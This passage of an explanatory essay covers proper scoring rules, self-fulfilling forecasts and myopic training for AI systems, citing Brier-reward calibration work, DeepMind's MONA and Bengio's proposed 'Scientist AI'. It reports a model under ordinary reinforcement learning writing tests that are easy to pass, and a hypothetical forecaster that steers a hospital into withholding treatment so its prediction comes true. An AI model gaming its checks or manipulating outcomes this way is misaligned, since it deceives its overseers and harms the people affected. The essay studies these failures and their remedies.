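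A forecaster who believes 70% and says 90% still has an expected penalty of 0.04, but an honest report now has an expected penalty of zero, whether the event is a coin toss or a near certainty. The oracle that could push a share price's chance of rising from 0.7 to 0.9 would be indifferent between those probabilities, and a non-myopic oracle would gain nothing from easier questions later.

This requires the client to see at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast and the same action, which might be possible with hospital patients but not with a presidential election. The score also doesn't favour good actions. If the forecaster persuades the hospital not to treat patients and then correctly predicts that 90% of them will die, its expected penalty is zero, the same as if it had told the truth.

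Repetition also helps with training. If the hospital has records of comparable patients with and without extra care, it can fit a separate forecast to each group. Boeken and colleagues show that a single round of retraining then gives correct forecasts, which no longer swing endlessly across the 70% threshold. This requires that some patients continue to receive extra care and others continue to go without it, whatever the forecast.

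### The same conditions in current AI systems

Developers now use proper scoring rules to train language models to state their confidence. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave a model one point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier penalty for its stated confidence. If $x$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $r$ is the confidence, the reward is

$$x - (r-x)^2 = 2rx - r^2,$$

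which is Savage's rule again. As with Alice's question about the most likely outcome, the model does best by giving the likeliest answer and stating its confidence honestly. Under the Brier penalty alone, it could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Compared with a reward for correctness only, this training made the models' confidence more reliable without making their answers less accurate.

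The independence condition holds here because the questions have fixed answers. It probably also holds fairly well in forecasting contests such as the Metaculus Cup, where AI systems compete alongside people, because few of the events are likely to depend on an entrant's forecast. That could change if investors and governments start to act on the AI systems' forecasts.

Google DeepMind's MONA (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", builds the myopia condition into training. It rewards each step an AI agent takes according to how good an overseer thinks the step is, and gives the step no credit for later results. In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, which is another form of Christiano's easier second question. MONA prevented this. It doesn't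 stop a model from gaming the reward within a single step, so it doesn't solve the share-price problem, and its usefulness depends on how well the overseer can judge a step in advance.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a "Scientist AI" with no goals. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would be consequence-blind in Hudson and Treutlein's sense, but its users would still have to decide whether to ask what will happen if nobody hears the answer or what will happen if they act on it in a particular way. For the intensive care patient, the answers to those two questions are 90% and 20%.
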